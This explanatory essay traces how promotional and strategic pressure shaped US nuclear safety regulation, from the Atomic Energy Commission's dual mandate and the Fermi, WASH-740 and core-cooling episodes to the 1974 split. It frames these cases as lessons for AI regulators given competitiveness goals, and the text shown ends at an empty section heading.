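# Nuclear safety regulators under promotional and strategic pressure, and what their history predicts for AI regulators

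## What a nuclear safety regulator does and how pressure reaches it

A nuclear safety regulator is a public body that decides whether a company may build and run a nuclear power plant, inspects the plant in operation, and can order it to shut down. Governments have usually also wanted more nuclear power, whether for electricity, for independence from imported fuel, or to compete with rival states, and some made one body or one chain of command responsible for both promotion and safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety, until Congress abolished the agency in 1974. Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted reactors, and a parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima accident concluded that the industry had captured the regulator. Governments are now asking some AI bodies to promote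 national competitiveness as well as protect safety, and the nuclear cases show what has happened over decades when governments combined the two goals.

### Licensing, inspection and shutdown

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) succeeded the AEC as regulator. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the two-step process that nearly all US reactors now running went through. A company that wants to build a reactor files a safety analysis report describing the design, the site, a range of hypothetical accidents and the equipment that would prevent or limit each one. NRC staff check that the file is complete enough to review. Then they examine the site's geology and population, the design, the emergency plans and the company's competence, and write up their conclusions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent expert panel, gives the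 commissioners its own opinion. A licensing board of one lawyer and two technical members holds a public hearing, which opponents can petition to join as full parties.

If the company succeeds, it gets a construction permit that lets it build the plant but not run it. The legal test is what the NRC calls "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety. To get an operating licence, the company files a second report on the final design, which the staff and the ACRS review again. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence to build and run a plant. The NRC must then verify a list of agreed inspections and tests before it lets the plant operate.

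Much of the review depends on the design basis, the set of accidents a plant must withstand. Under the definition in the NRC's *Design-basis accident* entry, the plant must withstand each one without losing the equipment that protects the public. If the design basis includes a six-metre flood, the operator must show that the walls, pumps and backup generators can cope with it. The plant might also survive a nine-metre flood, but the operator doesn't have to prove that because the flood is outside the design basis. Somebody has to choose the number, often from thin records of rare events, and every extra metre costs the owner money. If the number is too low, a plant can comply with every rule and still be dangerous.

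Once a plant is running, inspectors work on site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency has stationed resident inspectors at every US plant since 1977, and its specialists carry out another 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each. Inspectors cannot watch everything, so they check samples chosen by risk and past experience. Operators also report figures every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of running. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, set out in the NRC's *ROP Framework*, staff grade these figures and the inspectors' findings from green through white and yellow to red. As the grades worsen, the NRC inspects more, then issues formal orders, and may eventually suspend the licence.

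According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Overview*, the agency can issue notices of violation, fines and orders. An order can modify, suspend or revoke a licence over a health or safety problem even if the operator has committed no violation. The NRC can make an order effective immediately, so a plant may have to shut before its owner gets a hearing. A shutdown means the owner loses revenue and the region loses some of its electricity, so officials who use this power can expect complaints.

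Parts of this procedure are changing because the NRC is rewriting its rules to meet the licensing timelines in Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Contested hearings will now begin while staff are still reviewing the application, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026). Another rule limits ACRS reviews to novel designs and significant safety matters (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) said the whole revision covered 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, and asked whether the agency had studied their combined effect.

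### What the regulator cannot see for itself

At every step the regulator works largely from what the operator tells it. The NRC says it bases its review of a standard design "primarily on the information submitted by the applicant". Resident inspectors can walk into the control room, but the operator owns the instruments, runs most of the tests and employs the engineers who know the plant's quirks. Without the operator's engineers, a regulator would need something like a second engineering staff for each reactor.

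The NRC has partial remedies, though it can punish a misleading report only after someone discovers that it is misleading. Its inspectors check the accuracy of the quarterly figures, and the agency treats failure to report or to keep accurate records as an offence in itself, which can bring a fine. Federal law also protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation* page, and these employees may be the only people in a position to notice a false entry.

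### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by allowing an accident, or by blocking plants whose benefits exceed their risks. Let *B* be the net benefit of a plant over its life, excluding accidents, *p* the probability of a severe accident over that life, and *L* the loss the accident would cause. In this simple model, the plant is worth having if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. With invented figures of $5 billion for *B* and $500 billion for *L*, the break-even probability is 1 percent. Officials who estimate 2 percent when the true probability is 0.1 percent will refuse a plant worth having, and the opposite mistake will lead them to license one whose expected accident losses exceed its benefits.

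The NRC's legal test is adequate protection, not a calculation like this one, but the calculation shows why arguments about nuclear caution are so hard to settle. Nobody observes *p*. A plant with a 2 percent lifetime risk will most likely run for decades without a severe accident, and its clean record will look like proof that the licence was sound. Excessive caution is also harder to notice than an accident, which has victims and an inquiry. If a plant is never built, power is only somewhat more expensive or dirtier, and few people will trace that to a licensing office. Officials who expect blame only for accidents therefore have a reason to be too careful. Outside pressure for growth might correct that bias, but it might equally make them too lenient. The AEC's regulatory staff had to avoid both errors. According to the NRC's *History* page, they sought safety without "excessive requirements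 that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

### Promotion, strategy and capture

Promotional pressure is pressure on a safety regulator to help an industry grow. It can come from the regulator's own mandate, a ministry, legislators or firms. For example, a senator might complain that slow licensing is eliminating jobs at a reactor factory. Strategic pressure is pressure that people justify by citing national security, energy security or rivalry with other states, as when a senator warns that a rival power will sell reactors to countries still waiting for American ones. The same speech often applies both kinds. Safety agencies find strategic arguments harder to answer, because their engineers have no special expertise in the balance of power and some of the evidence may be secret.

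Strategic arguments can also serve an industry well. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) took the example of US quotas on imported oil, which were officially justified on the grounds that national defence required a domestic supply in case of war. Stigler estimated that the quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. He observed that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply, since the treasury would have kept the profits that the quotas gave to refiners. His reasoning suggests asking of any strategic argument whether a cheaper measure would reach the stated goal without favouring the industry.

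Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms organise to get things that only a state can provide, above all control over the entry of rivals, while the voters who pay rarely find it worthwhile to resist. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is now the standard reference for the idea. His theory fits nuclear safety imperfectly, because the firms it describes mostly want rules that keep competitors out, while a reactor builder under a strict safety regulator is more likely to want weaker rules.

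The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars have found capture far too easily. They object to Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss's cautionary example is a famous 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that supervised the railroads would come to share the railroads' view. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested observer predicted it.

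On their definition, capture has to be consistent or repeated, so one bad licence is not enough, and the industry's own intent and action have to bring it about. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken;
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

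The test is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it will miss some real cases. Firms seldom write down that they mean to harm the public, and in nuclear safety the relevant meetings may leave no minutes. The first requirement is also hard to apply. Engstrom (2013) argues that any charge of capture depends on a view of what the public interest is, and on working out what policy the regulator would otherwise have chosen, which is difficult. For a reactor, that means taking a position on the arithmetic above. The test is still useful because without it every licence that pleases a utility would count as evidence of capture, including those an honest regulator would have granted.

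Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than with none, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing the agency. They suspect that weak capture is common, so a finding of capture is not enough reason to abolish a regulation or an agency.

Political override is different because an elected government imposes its own choice on the regulator, openly or not. If a president wants reactors for reasons of state that no firm suggested, a regulator who gives way has not served the industry in the sense of the third requirement, even if the industry welcomes the result. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the public interest can be read from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. By that standard, a regulator who hurries after Congress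 changes the law to favour speed is obeying the law. But a minister who demands speed while the statute still puts safety first is overriding the regulator and arguably the legislature as well.

Some cases mix capture and override, as when firms lobby a president's staff and the president then orders the regulator to hurry. Which label fits depends on who proposed what, and when. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Banning officials from taking industry jobs helps against capture but not override. Protecting the regulator from the executive helps against override, but gives voters less say over how much risk to accept.

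### Seven pressure channels

Seven pressure channels, the routes by which pressure reaches a regulator, recur in the nuclear cases. The examples in the table are invented.

| Channel | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The law gives the regulator a goal besides safety. | A statute tells the regulator to protect the public and to double the reactor fleet by 2045. |
| Appointments | Those who choose or dismiss the regulator's leaders favour compliant ones. | A minister replaces a strict chair with a reactor company's former sales director. |
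| Money | Those who control the budget reward or punish. | Legislators cut the inspection budget by a third after the regulator shuts a plant. |
| Deadlines | A fixed date limits how much the staff can check. | Staff who expect to need 30 months for a new design get nine. |
| Information | The operator controls what the regulator knows. | A utility sends in the pipe measurements that look good and keeps the rest. |
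| Review of its decisions | Another office can block or rewrite what the regulator decides. | The cabinet office sends back a rule on flood walls as too expensive. |
| Bypass | The government sends the project to another authority. | The defence ministry approves a reactor on an army base that sells its power to the next town. |

Some of these channels are easier for outsiders to see than others. A mandate or a deadline is usually in a public document, but an understanding between a minister and a future chair isn't, nor is a missing measurement. Pressure can also move from one channel to another. If a regulator has a secure budget and stubborn commissioners, the next project may bypass it.

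### Independence, and the international rule

Formal independence is independence as written in law, for instance a separate agency with fixed terms of office. One common device is for-cause removal protection, which allows officials to be dismissed only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. Actual independence is independence in practice. A commissioner protected from dismissal may still avoid a ruling that would prevent their reappointment. A safety chief inside a ministry may win every argument without any legal protection, because no minister wants newspapers to report a resignation. For-cause protection also covers only part of one channel of pressure and does not address budgets, deadlines or bypass.

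The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), adopted at a conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets minimum requirements for national regulators. It had 95 parties by April 2024 (IAEA, 2024). Article 8 requires each party to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

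The treaty does not define "effective". Article 8 separates functions but does not mention separate organisations, so a government can argue that two divisions of one ministry satisfy it. The treaty also does not specify who appoints or dismisses the head of the regulator, or who sets its budget. The article clearly covers an energy ministry that has reactors to sell. It is much less clear how far it covers a head of government who wants reactors for strategic reasons. Article 6 explicitly allows wider interests to affect the timing of some closures. If a state has to close an old plant because it cannot bring the plant up to standard, it may consider its energy needs and the economic impact when deciding when to close it.

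The treaty is lightly enforced, and its preamble describes it as an "incentive" convention. Governments report on their own compliance and review one another's reports in confidential debates, at meetings no more than three years apart. If two governments disagree about what article 8 means, they only have to consult each other.

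## The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1973

From 1946 to January 1975 the United States had none of the separation that article 8 now requires. The AEC's five commissioners were responsible for building the country's nuclear weapons, encouraging companies to develop nuclear power, and judging whether those companies' reactors were safe.

Congress gave them these jobs in two stages. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a government monopoly, so no company could own a reactor or its fuel. The AEC's main duty was to make bombs and the uranium and plutonium for them. The Act also encouraged peaceful uses, but the agency put off major civilian projects until the weapons programme was well established. *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history Mazuzan and Walker wrote for the NRC, recounts this delay. Weapons still came first in the 1950s, when fallout from bomb tests alarmed the public. The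 AEC played down the hazard, partly because its leaders thought falling behind the Soviet Union in the arms race was much more dangerous.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under AEC licences. It also directed the agency to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy, as far as national defence and public health and safety allowed. Some members of Congress had considered creating a separate safety agency. But nuclear engineers were scarce, two agencies would have competed for them, and a conflict of interest seemed a minor drawback compared with the benefit of getting an industry started.

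The Cold War, rather than demand for electricity, made nuclear power urgent for the United States. Coal, oil and gas were plentiful, and experts thought the country would not need nuclear power for at least a generation. But Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, warned in 1953 that "power hungry countries" would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the nuclear power race. Chet Holifield, a California congressman, declared that the United States would "not take second place in the contest". This strategic pressure existed before there was a nuclear power industry of any size.

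Holifield sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose nine senators and nine representatives handled all atomic legislation. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and other members of Congress mostly deferred to it. The committee oversaw the AEC, but it also wanted reactors built quickly. At its first annual hearings on the state of the industry, in early 1955, members urged the AEC to keep licensing simple and fast. The committee's Democrats quarrelled bitterly with the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, but largely over whether the government or private companies should build the reactors.

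AEC commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". When the general manager proposed a full-time staff to assess reactor hazards, Libby asked whether the change would affect reactor development. The general manager answered that reactor work might stall without the staff. The new staff soon joined the Division of Civilian Application, whose head, Harold Price, licensed private reactors and also promoted civilian uses of atomic energy. The division could not do its own research, so it relied on the AEC's reactor developers, the applicants and an outside panel of part-time advisers for most of its technical information.

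### The Fermi reactor

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) began in 1947 as the Reactor Safeguard Committee, under the physicist Edward Teller. Teller asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that it couldn't happen. The committee then tried to think of a worse one. His friends called the committee the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The AEC formed the ACRS in 1953 by merging Teller's committee with a panel that advised on reactor sites. The AEC could reject the ACRS's advice, and it treated the committee's reports as internal papers.

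In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, led by Detroit Edison's president, Walker Cisler, applied for a permit to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, between Detroit and Toledo. The reactor would be a fast breeder, a type that produces new fuel as it runs, and would use liquid sodium as its coolant. The company later named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

The AEC already had reason for concern about breeders. Under some conditions, the chain reaction in its small test breeder in Idaho sped up as the core heated up, which made the reactor harder to control. During an experiment in November 1955, the fuel rods bowed in the heat, the reaction sped up, and part of the core melted within seconds. The proposed reactor was far larger, and the AEC did not plan to finish an intermediate model until 1959.

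On 6 June 1956 the ACRS's chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. The panel asked for a much larger programme of experiments, and its more cautious members wanted a full-scale prototype at a remote site. Harvey Brooks, who led the panel's work on breeders, was among the optimists, but he too warned that a technology this new always produces serious surprises, often from apparently trivial details. He thought the commissioners should decide what probability of an accident to accept, given the programme's national importance.

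Strauss had meanwhile told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the commission hadn't yet decided on the permit. The next day Murray read the ACRS's conclusions into the subcommittee's record to support a request for more research money, and privately told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, about them. The AEC refused to give the ACRS's report to the governor of Michigan. It sent the Joint Committee a copy and asked it to keep the report confidential, and the committee sent the copy back.

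Price's staff acknowledged the gaps in knowledge but expected the company and the AEC to close them before the reactor was ready to run. When the commissioners met to vote on 1 August, Murray asked McCullough whether the ACRS had changed its view, and McCullough said it hadn't. Another commissioner, Harold Vance, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The commissioners approved the permit three to one, with Murray against, and the majority kept the split out of the press release. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August and withheld the ACRS report until October.

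The permit allowed the company only to build the reactor, and McCullough himself told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice. The commissioners had taken a risk, but in principle they could still stop the project. Hiding the experts' doubts from the people who would live near the reactor was much harder to defend. The doubts became public because Murray and Anderson were both feuding with Strauss, and because Democrats who wanted government reactors saw a chance to embarrass a Republican administration. Without those quarrels, the public might not have learned of the doubts until construction was well under way.

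Anderson used the affair to change the law. In 1957 Congress made the ACRS a statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor (a duty that the NRC narrowed in 2026), ordered its reports published, and required a public hearing on each application. The AEC objected that publication would make the experts less candid and that hearings would cause delay. It gave way because Anderson had attached his amendments to an insurance bill that it badly wanted. Holifield proposed that an adverse ACRS report should block a licence, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the proposal, so the panel still couldn't stop a reactor.

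Three trade unions with members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit. They won in the court of appeals in June 1960, by two judges to one, and lost in the Supreme Court a year later by seven to two. The majority held that the AEC could wait to make its definitive safety finding until the company applied for an operating licence. It did not rule on whether the reactor was safe. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that by then, "when millions have been invested, the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Warren Burger, who dissented in the lower court, had refused to believe that the AEC would relax its standards to rescue investors. Neither could prove his point in advance, but Douglas had identified a weakness in two-step licensing that was especially serious because the AEC wanted the reactor to succeed.

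The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and part of the fuel melted. The reactor was running at low power. The operators shut it down, and nobody was hurt. The accident did not settle the argument of 1956, because the AEC could say that its safeguards had worked, but the cause was the sort of trivial detail that Brooks had expected to go wrong.

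### WASH-740 and the insurance law

The insurance bill that carried Anderson's amendments became the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers had pooled together to offer about $60 million of liability cover for each plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry. Reactor builders said this wasn't enough. Francis McCune, a General Electric manager, told the Joint Committee in March 1957 that unless Congress passed a law, his company would stop work on a large reactor it was building at Dresden, Illinois.

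Anderson had asked the AEC for a study of how much damage an accident might do. Brookhaven National Laboratory, under contract to the agency, completed the study, known as WASH-740, in March 1957. WASH-740 considered a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a major city. Its worst case assumed that half of the radioactive fission products escaped into the air, killing up to 3,400 people, injuring 43,000 and causing about $7 billion of property damage.

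They had far less to go on when they estimated how likely this was. Some of the experts they asked refused to give a number. Others put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, figures that the researchers admitted had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Taking the most pessimistic of these odds, a fleet of 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, they worked out the average risk:

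100 reactors × 1/100,000 accidents a year × 3,000 deaths = 3 deaths a year

That gave each American about a one in 50 million chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident. The average is less comforting than it looks, because three deaths a year here means 3,000 deaths at once every thousand years or so. It also depends entirely on the guess of one in 100,000.

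The Act, which President Eisenhower signed in September 1957, added $500 million of government indemnity to the available private insurance and capped the industry's liability at the total, $560 million. This was 8 percent of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, had chosen $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC had proposed unlimited indemnity, which would have protected victims better, but it accepted the cap to get a law passed.

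The AEC was fairly open in this episode. It gave Congress the study before the vote, and Holifield used the study's worst case to argue that the bill would subsidise companies to take undue risks with public safety. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, his objection was that an owner deciding how much to spend on safety would no longer have to count the whole of *L*. But without the law, victims of a large accident would have had to sue a company whose assets might not cover their losses. The industry pressed for the law, but the public got something from it too, so by Carpenter and Moss's test it is a doubtful example of capture.

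In 1964 the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update WASH-740, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). Reactors had grown and held more fission products, so Brookhaven now estimated that an accident would do more damage. The AEC hoped that a formal estimate of the odds would put the damage in context. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, could show only that major accidents were no more frequent than one per 500 years of reactor operation. At that upper limit, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second method put the odds so low that, even on its pessimistic estimate, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The regulatory staff thought both results useless, and the AEC published nothing.

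The AEC continued to refuse requests for the update from opponents of nuclear power and from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, though it promised Gravel a completely new study. In 1957 it had published reassuring odds that had no demonstrable basis, which weakens the otherwise reasonable defense that it was withholding numbers it thought meaningless. The promised study eventually became the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the AEC's general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, hoped would "bury" WASH-740.

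### From distance to emergency cooling

The AEC's early reactors relied on distance for safety. In 1948 Teller's committee worked out a rule for how far a reactor should be from the nearest residents if half its fission products escaped:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

*R* is the radius of the empty zone in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts of heat needed a radius of one mile. A modern plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat and would need a radius of 17 miles.

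Utilities wanted to build reactors near the cities they served because transmission lines were expensive. They enclosed the reactors in containment buildings, gas-tight shells designed to hold whatever escaped from a damaged core, and in exchange the AEC accepted much smaller distances between reactors and populated areas.

In 1966 the ACRS found that it could no longer count on containment either. Fission products keep giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water drains away, the fuel can melt. While reviewing plants at Dresden and at Indian Point, north of New York City, experts realised that in reactors this large the molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel and then breach the containment building. They called this the China syndrome, after a joke that the fuel would melt through the Earth to China.

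Some ACRS members wanted stronger containment and more varied safety systems. General Electric proposed instead to make emergency core cooling (the pumps and pipes that flood the core after a coolant pipe breaks) so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. The AEC refused to relax containment requirements outright, but it largely adopted the industry's approach. An AEC task force endorsed highly reliable cooling, and the agency shifted its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of the cooling systems. A 1965 draft of its design rules had required containment to survive even if emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, argued that research on extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

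The change made sense if the cooling worked. It also suited the agency, which had large reactors waiting for licenses. Otherwise it would have had to stop approving them near cities until someone worked out how to contain a molten core.

The licensing of Indian Point 2 shows how the AEC handled the question. The ACRS wrote that the plant's emergency cooling needed a greater flow of water. It thought the company, Consolidated Edison, could solve the problem during construction, but wanted to review the final design before any "irrevocable commitments". In October 1966, in the same week as the Fermi meltdown, the licensing board ordered the AEC's staff to issue a construction permit. The board noted that applicants usually kept the ACRS informed, and had no doubt that the AEC would agree to the review. A year later Conway (1967), the Joint Committee's executive director, forwarded the AEC a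 complaint from a citizen, Elizabeth Hogan. She asked whether anything obliged the company to submit the design in time, and said a conservation group had been unable to raise its questions at the hearing.

Hogan could quote the ACRS's doubts because the 1957 law had made them public. The AEC had denied Michigan authorities the same access in 1956. But it was still issuing permits first and resolving safety questions during construction, the practice that had worried Douglas.

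### Calvert Cliffs and the referee

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on January 1, 1970, requiring federal agencies to weigh environmental harm before making major decisions. The AEC complied as narrowly as it could. It delayed applying parts of the law for more than a year, and its rules allowed licensing boards to ignore environmental problems that nobody had raised at a hearing. It also left the most severe accidents out of its environmental statements, arguing that their probability was about one in 100 million, a figure based on judgement.

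Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the agency in harsh terms. The judges ordered it to consider a much broader range of hazards, including those unrelated to radiation, and rejected a looming electricity shortage as an excuse for delaying the review. The commissioners had treated their new legal duty to conduct this review as an obstacle to building plants. The AEC's rules were public, so the case did not depend on secret information.

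Nixon then brought in commissioners from outside the nuclear world. The new chairman, the economist James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal the ruling. In October 1971 he told a meeting of the nuclear industry that the AEC would act as a referee serving the public interest, and that companies should fight their own political battles. But the Act of 1954 still required the agency to promote nuclear power, and it was still developing breeder reactors. Schlesinger could change the agency's attitude only while he and like-minded colleagues ran it, and he left in early 1973 to head the Central Intelligence Agency.

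### The core cooling hearings

By then the AEC was in trouble over emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, engineers drained an electrically heated model of a reactor through a break and turned on its emergency cooling. Steam pressure held the cooling water back, and most of it ran out through the same break.

The AEC replied that the model was too small and too unlike a power reactor to prove that real systems would fail. This was true, but it also meant that no experiment had shown they would work. In June 1971 the agency issued interim criteria that let companies use computer calculations to show that the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. Cladding that gets too hot reacts with steam, turns brittle and can shatter, which makes the fuel harder to cool.

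Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the criteria, and the AEC held public hearings on them from January 1972 into 1973. Some AEC engineers and researchers at AEC-funded laboratories doubted that the calculations justified the agency's confidence. According to Wellock, opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position, and the agency came across as a zealous promoter with little commitment to safety.

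In December 1973 the commissioners adopted final criteria. They lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees, restricted how much of the cladding could oxidise and required more cautious assumptions in the calculations. These changes met some of the dissenters' demands, but the AEC still allowed companies to use computer calculations to show that their reactors met the criteria. In 1978 researchers finally ran the experiment with nuclear fuel, in a larger test reactor in Idaho, and the core stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. But the AEC had licensed large reactors for years without that evidence.

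### How good was the AEC's defence?

The AEC's officials said, with some justification, that they were regulating a technology with hardly any history. Price told the Joint Committee in 1956 that comprehensive safety standards would be pointless until designers had settled on particular types of reactor. But inexperience can also be a reason to go slowly, and the AEC let plants grow faster than its knowledge. The financial incentive to build larger plants was strong. *The Technology of Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1964 textbook edited by T. J. Thompson and J. G. Beckerley, noted that one new plant would generate about three times as much power as its predecessor for only about twice the cost. Hogan attached pages from the textbook to her complaint.

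The agency also pointed to its conservative margins. Designers did assume severe accidents and build in duplicate equipment, and until the 1970s no civilian reactor accident in the United States had seriously harmed the public. But the same textbook pages, which Conway forwarded to the AEC, describe how competition with coal and oil pushed companies to run fuel harder, build closer to cities and accept narrower margins. The AEC was also sometimes less cautious than it appeared. In assessing Indian Point 2, its staff wrote that they could not analyse whether a fire in the control wiring might send the reactor's power out of control. They searched for records of such an accident, found none, and judged the requirement satisfied.

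The defence is strongest for the regulatory staff, many of whom took safety seriously and resisted the industry. Around 1970 they argued with reactor manufacturers over what would happen if a routine fault occurred and the control rods then failed to shut the reactor down. General Electric put the odds of this at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, called this "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". AEC staff estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in every thousand attempts. Hanauer was right to object, but reactors kept running for another 15 years before the dispute was resolved.

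Most of the pressure on these engineers came from the AEC's mandate. The commissioners who received their warnings were also responsible for the growth of nuclear power, and they controlled what the public heard. In 1956 Price and the AEC's general counsel had opposed a separate regulator, arguing that good engineers would not want to work there, cut off from the laboratories and from colleagues who built reactors. David Toll, a lawyer on the Joint Committee's staff, largely agreed in his 1957 study of the question, but he expected the argument to weaken once companies were producing commercial power. By 1972 they were, and members of the Joint Committee, which had supported the AEC for 25 years, were talking about breaking up the agency.

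## The 1974 split and the test at Three Mile Island

Congress broke up the AEC in October 1974, and distrust of its safety work was only one of the reasons. In March 1971, President Nixon had asked Congress to create a Department of Natural Resources that would have controlled the AEC's research policy and funding but left the agency otherwise intact, still promoting and licensing reactors. In June 1973 he proposed splitting the agency. A new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would run the AEC's laboratories alongside federal research on coal, solar power and other energy sources, and a separate commission would license reactors.

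The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), traced this change to a growing belief in energy research and a wish to make full use of the AEC's facilities. The plan was already several months old in October 1973, when the Arab oil embargo against the United States made it urgent. On 7 November Nixon, who wanted the country to become self-sufficient in energy, asked Congress on national television to deal with ERDA and the new regulator before the more controversial parts of his reorganisation. Strategic pressure thus helped to separate promotion from safety, after helping to combine them in one agency in the 1950s. Once the laboratories belonged to an agency for every kind of energy, the reactor regulators had to be placed in a different one.

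Members of the committee also acknowledged growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between the AEC's two jobs, and called its regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the division received $9 million of the $239 million that the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 its share had risen to $54 million of $386 million, but it employed only 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff. Forecasters expected the country to go from 43 reactors to 1,000 by 2000. An internal AEC study had found that companies' protection of bomb-grade material against theft was "entirely inadequate".

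A third motive was to speed up licensing. Calvert Cliffs and the core cooling hearings had shown that people who distrusted the AEC could delay its decisions for months or years, so a more credible regulator might license plants faster. The committee also gave the new regulator authority over ERDA's demonstration reactors, partly so that officials would learn new designs early and could license the commercial versions sooner.

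Opponents of nuclear power could support the bill too. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists and a representative of Friends of the Earth both testified in December 1973. Environmental groups worried that ERDA would favour nuclear power, since most of its people would come from the AEC, and they wanted a strong regulator to counter it. The bill's House sponsor, by contrast, was Chet Holifield, who had wanted to win the nuclear power race in the 1950s. Even the AEC recommended that the president sign the bill abolishing it, according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) file.

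According to the NRC's history blog, the industry and antinuclear activists both welcomed the new agency. The industry thought an honest regulator would confirm that reactors were safe, and the activists thought it would uncover dangers that the AEC had played down. The bill made the regulator independent without specifying how strict it should be, so nobody had to settle that disagreement before voting.

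### What the Act changed

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the NRC and ERDA began work on 19 January 1975. ERDA took over the AEC's weapons programme, laboratories and reactor development. It became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE) on 1 October 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Ford's budget office expected the AEC's two successors to be very unequal in their first year, with about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees for ERDA and about $140 million and 1,900 employees for the NRC.

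Five commissioners ran the NRC. The president nominated them for five-year terms, the Senate had to confirm them, and no more than three could belong to the same party. A president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. That protection lasted until 2026, and no president dismissed a sitting commissioner before June 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society.

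Nixon's original bill would have changed much less. It would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, let its commissioners keep their seats without a new Senate vote, and left the regulatory division as it was. The Senate Committee on Government Operations insisted that every commissioner face confirmation. The staff had reported to the commissioners through a director of regulation. The committee abolished that post so that the heads of the main offices could go directly to the commissioners.

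The committee's most important addition was probably a research office. AEC regulators had depended on the agency's reactor developers for experiments, which gave the promotional side considerable control over what the safety side could learn. The Act gave the NRC its own research managers and money to commission work. Budget officials expected safety research to take $53 million of the NRC's $125 million operating budget. Most of the laboratories still belonged to the larger ERDA, though, so the NRC could choose what to study but often had to rely on ERDA's scientists to do the research.

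Some of the AEC's old conflict also remained on the military side. According to the NRC, the Act gave it no general authority over defence nuclear facilities, so ERDA and later DOE were responsible for the safety of weapons plants they also ran.

### What stayed the same

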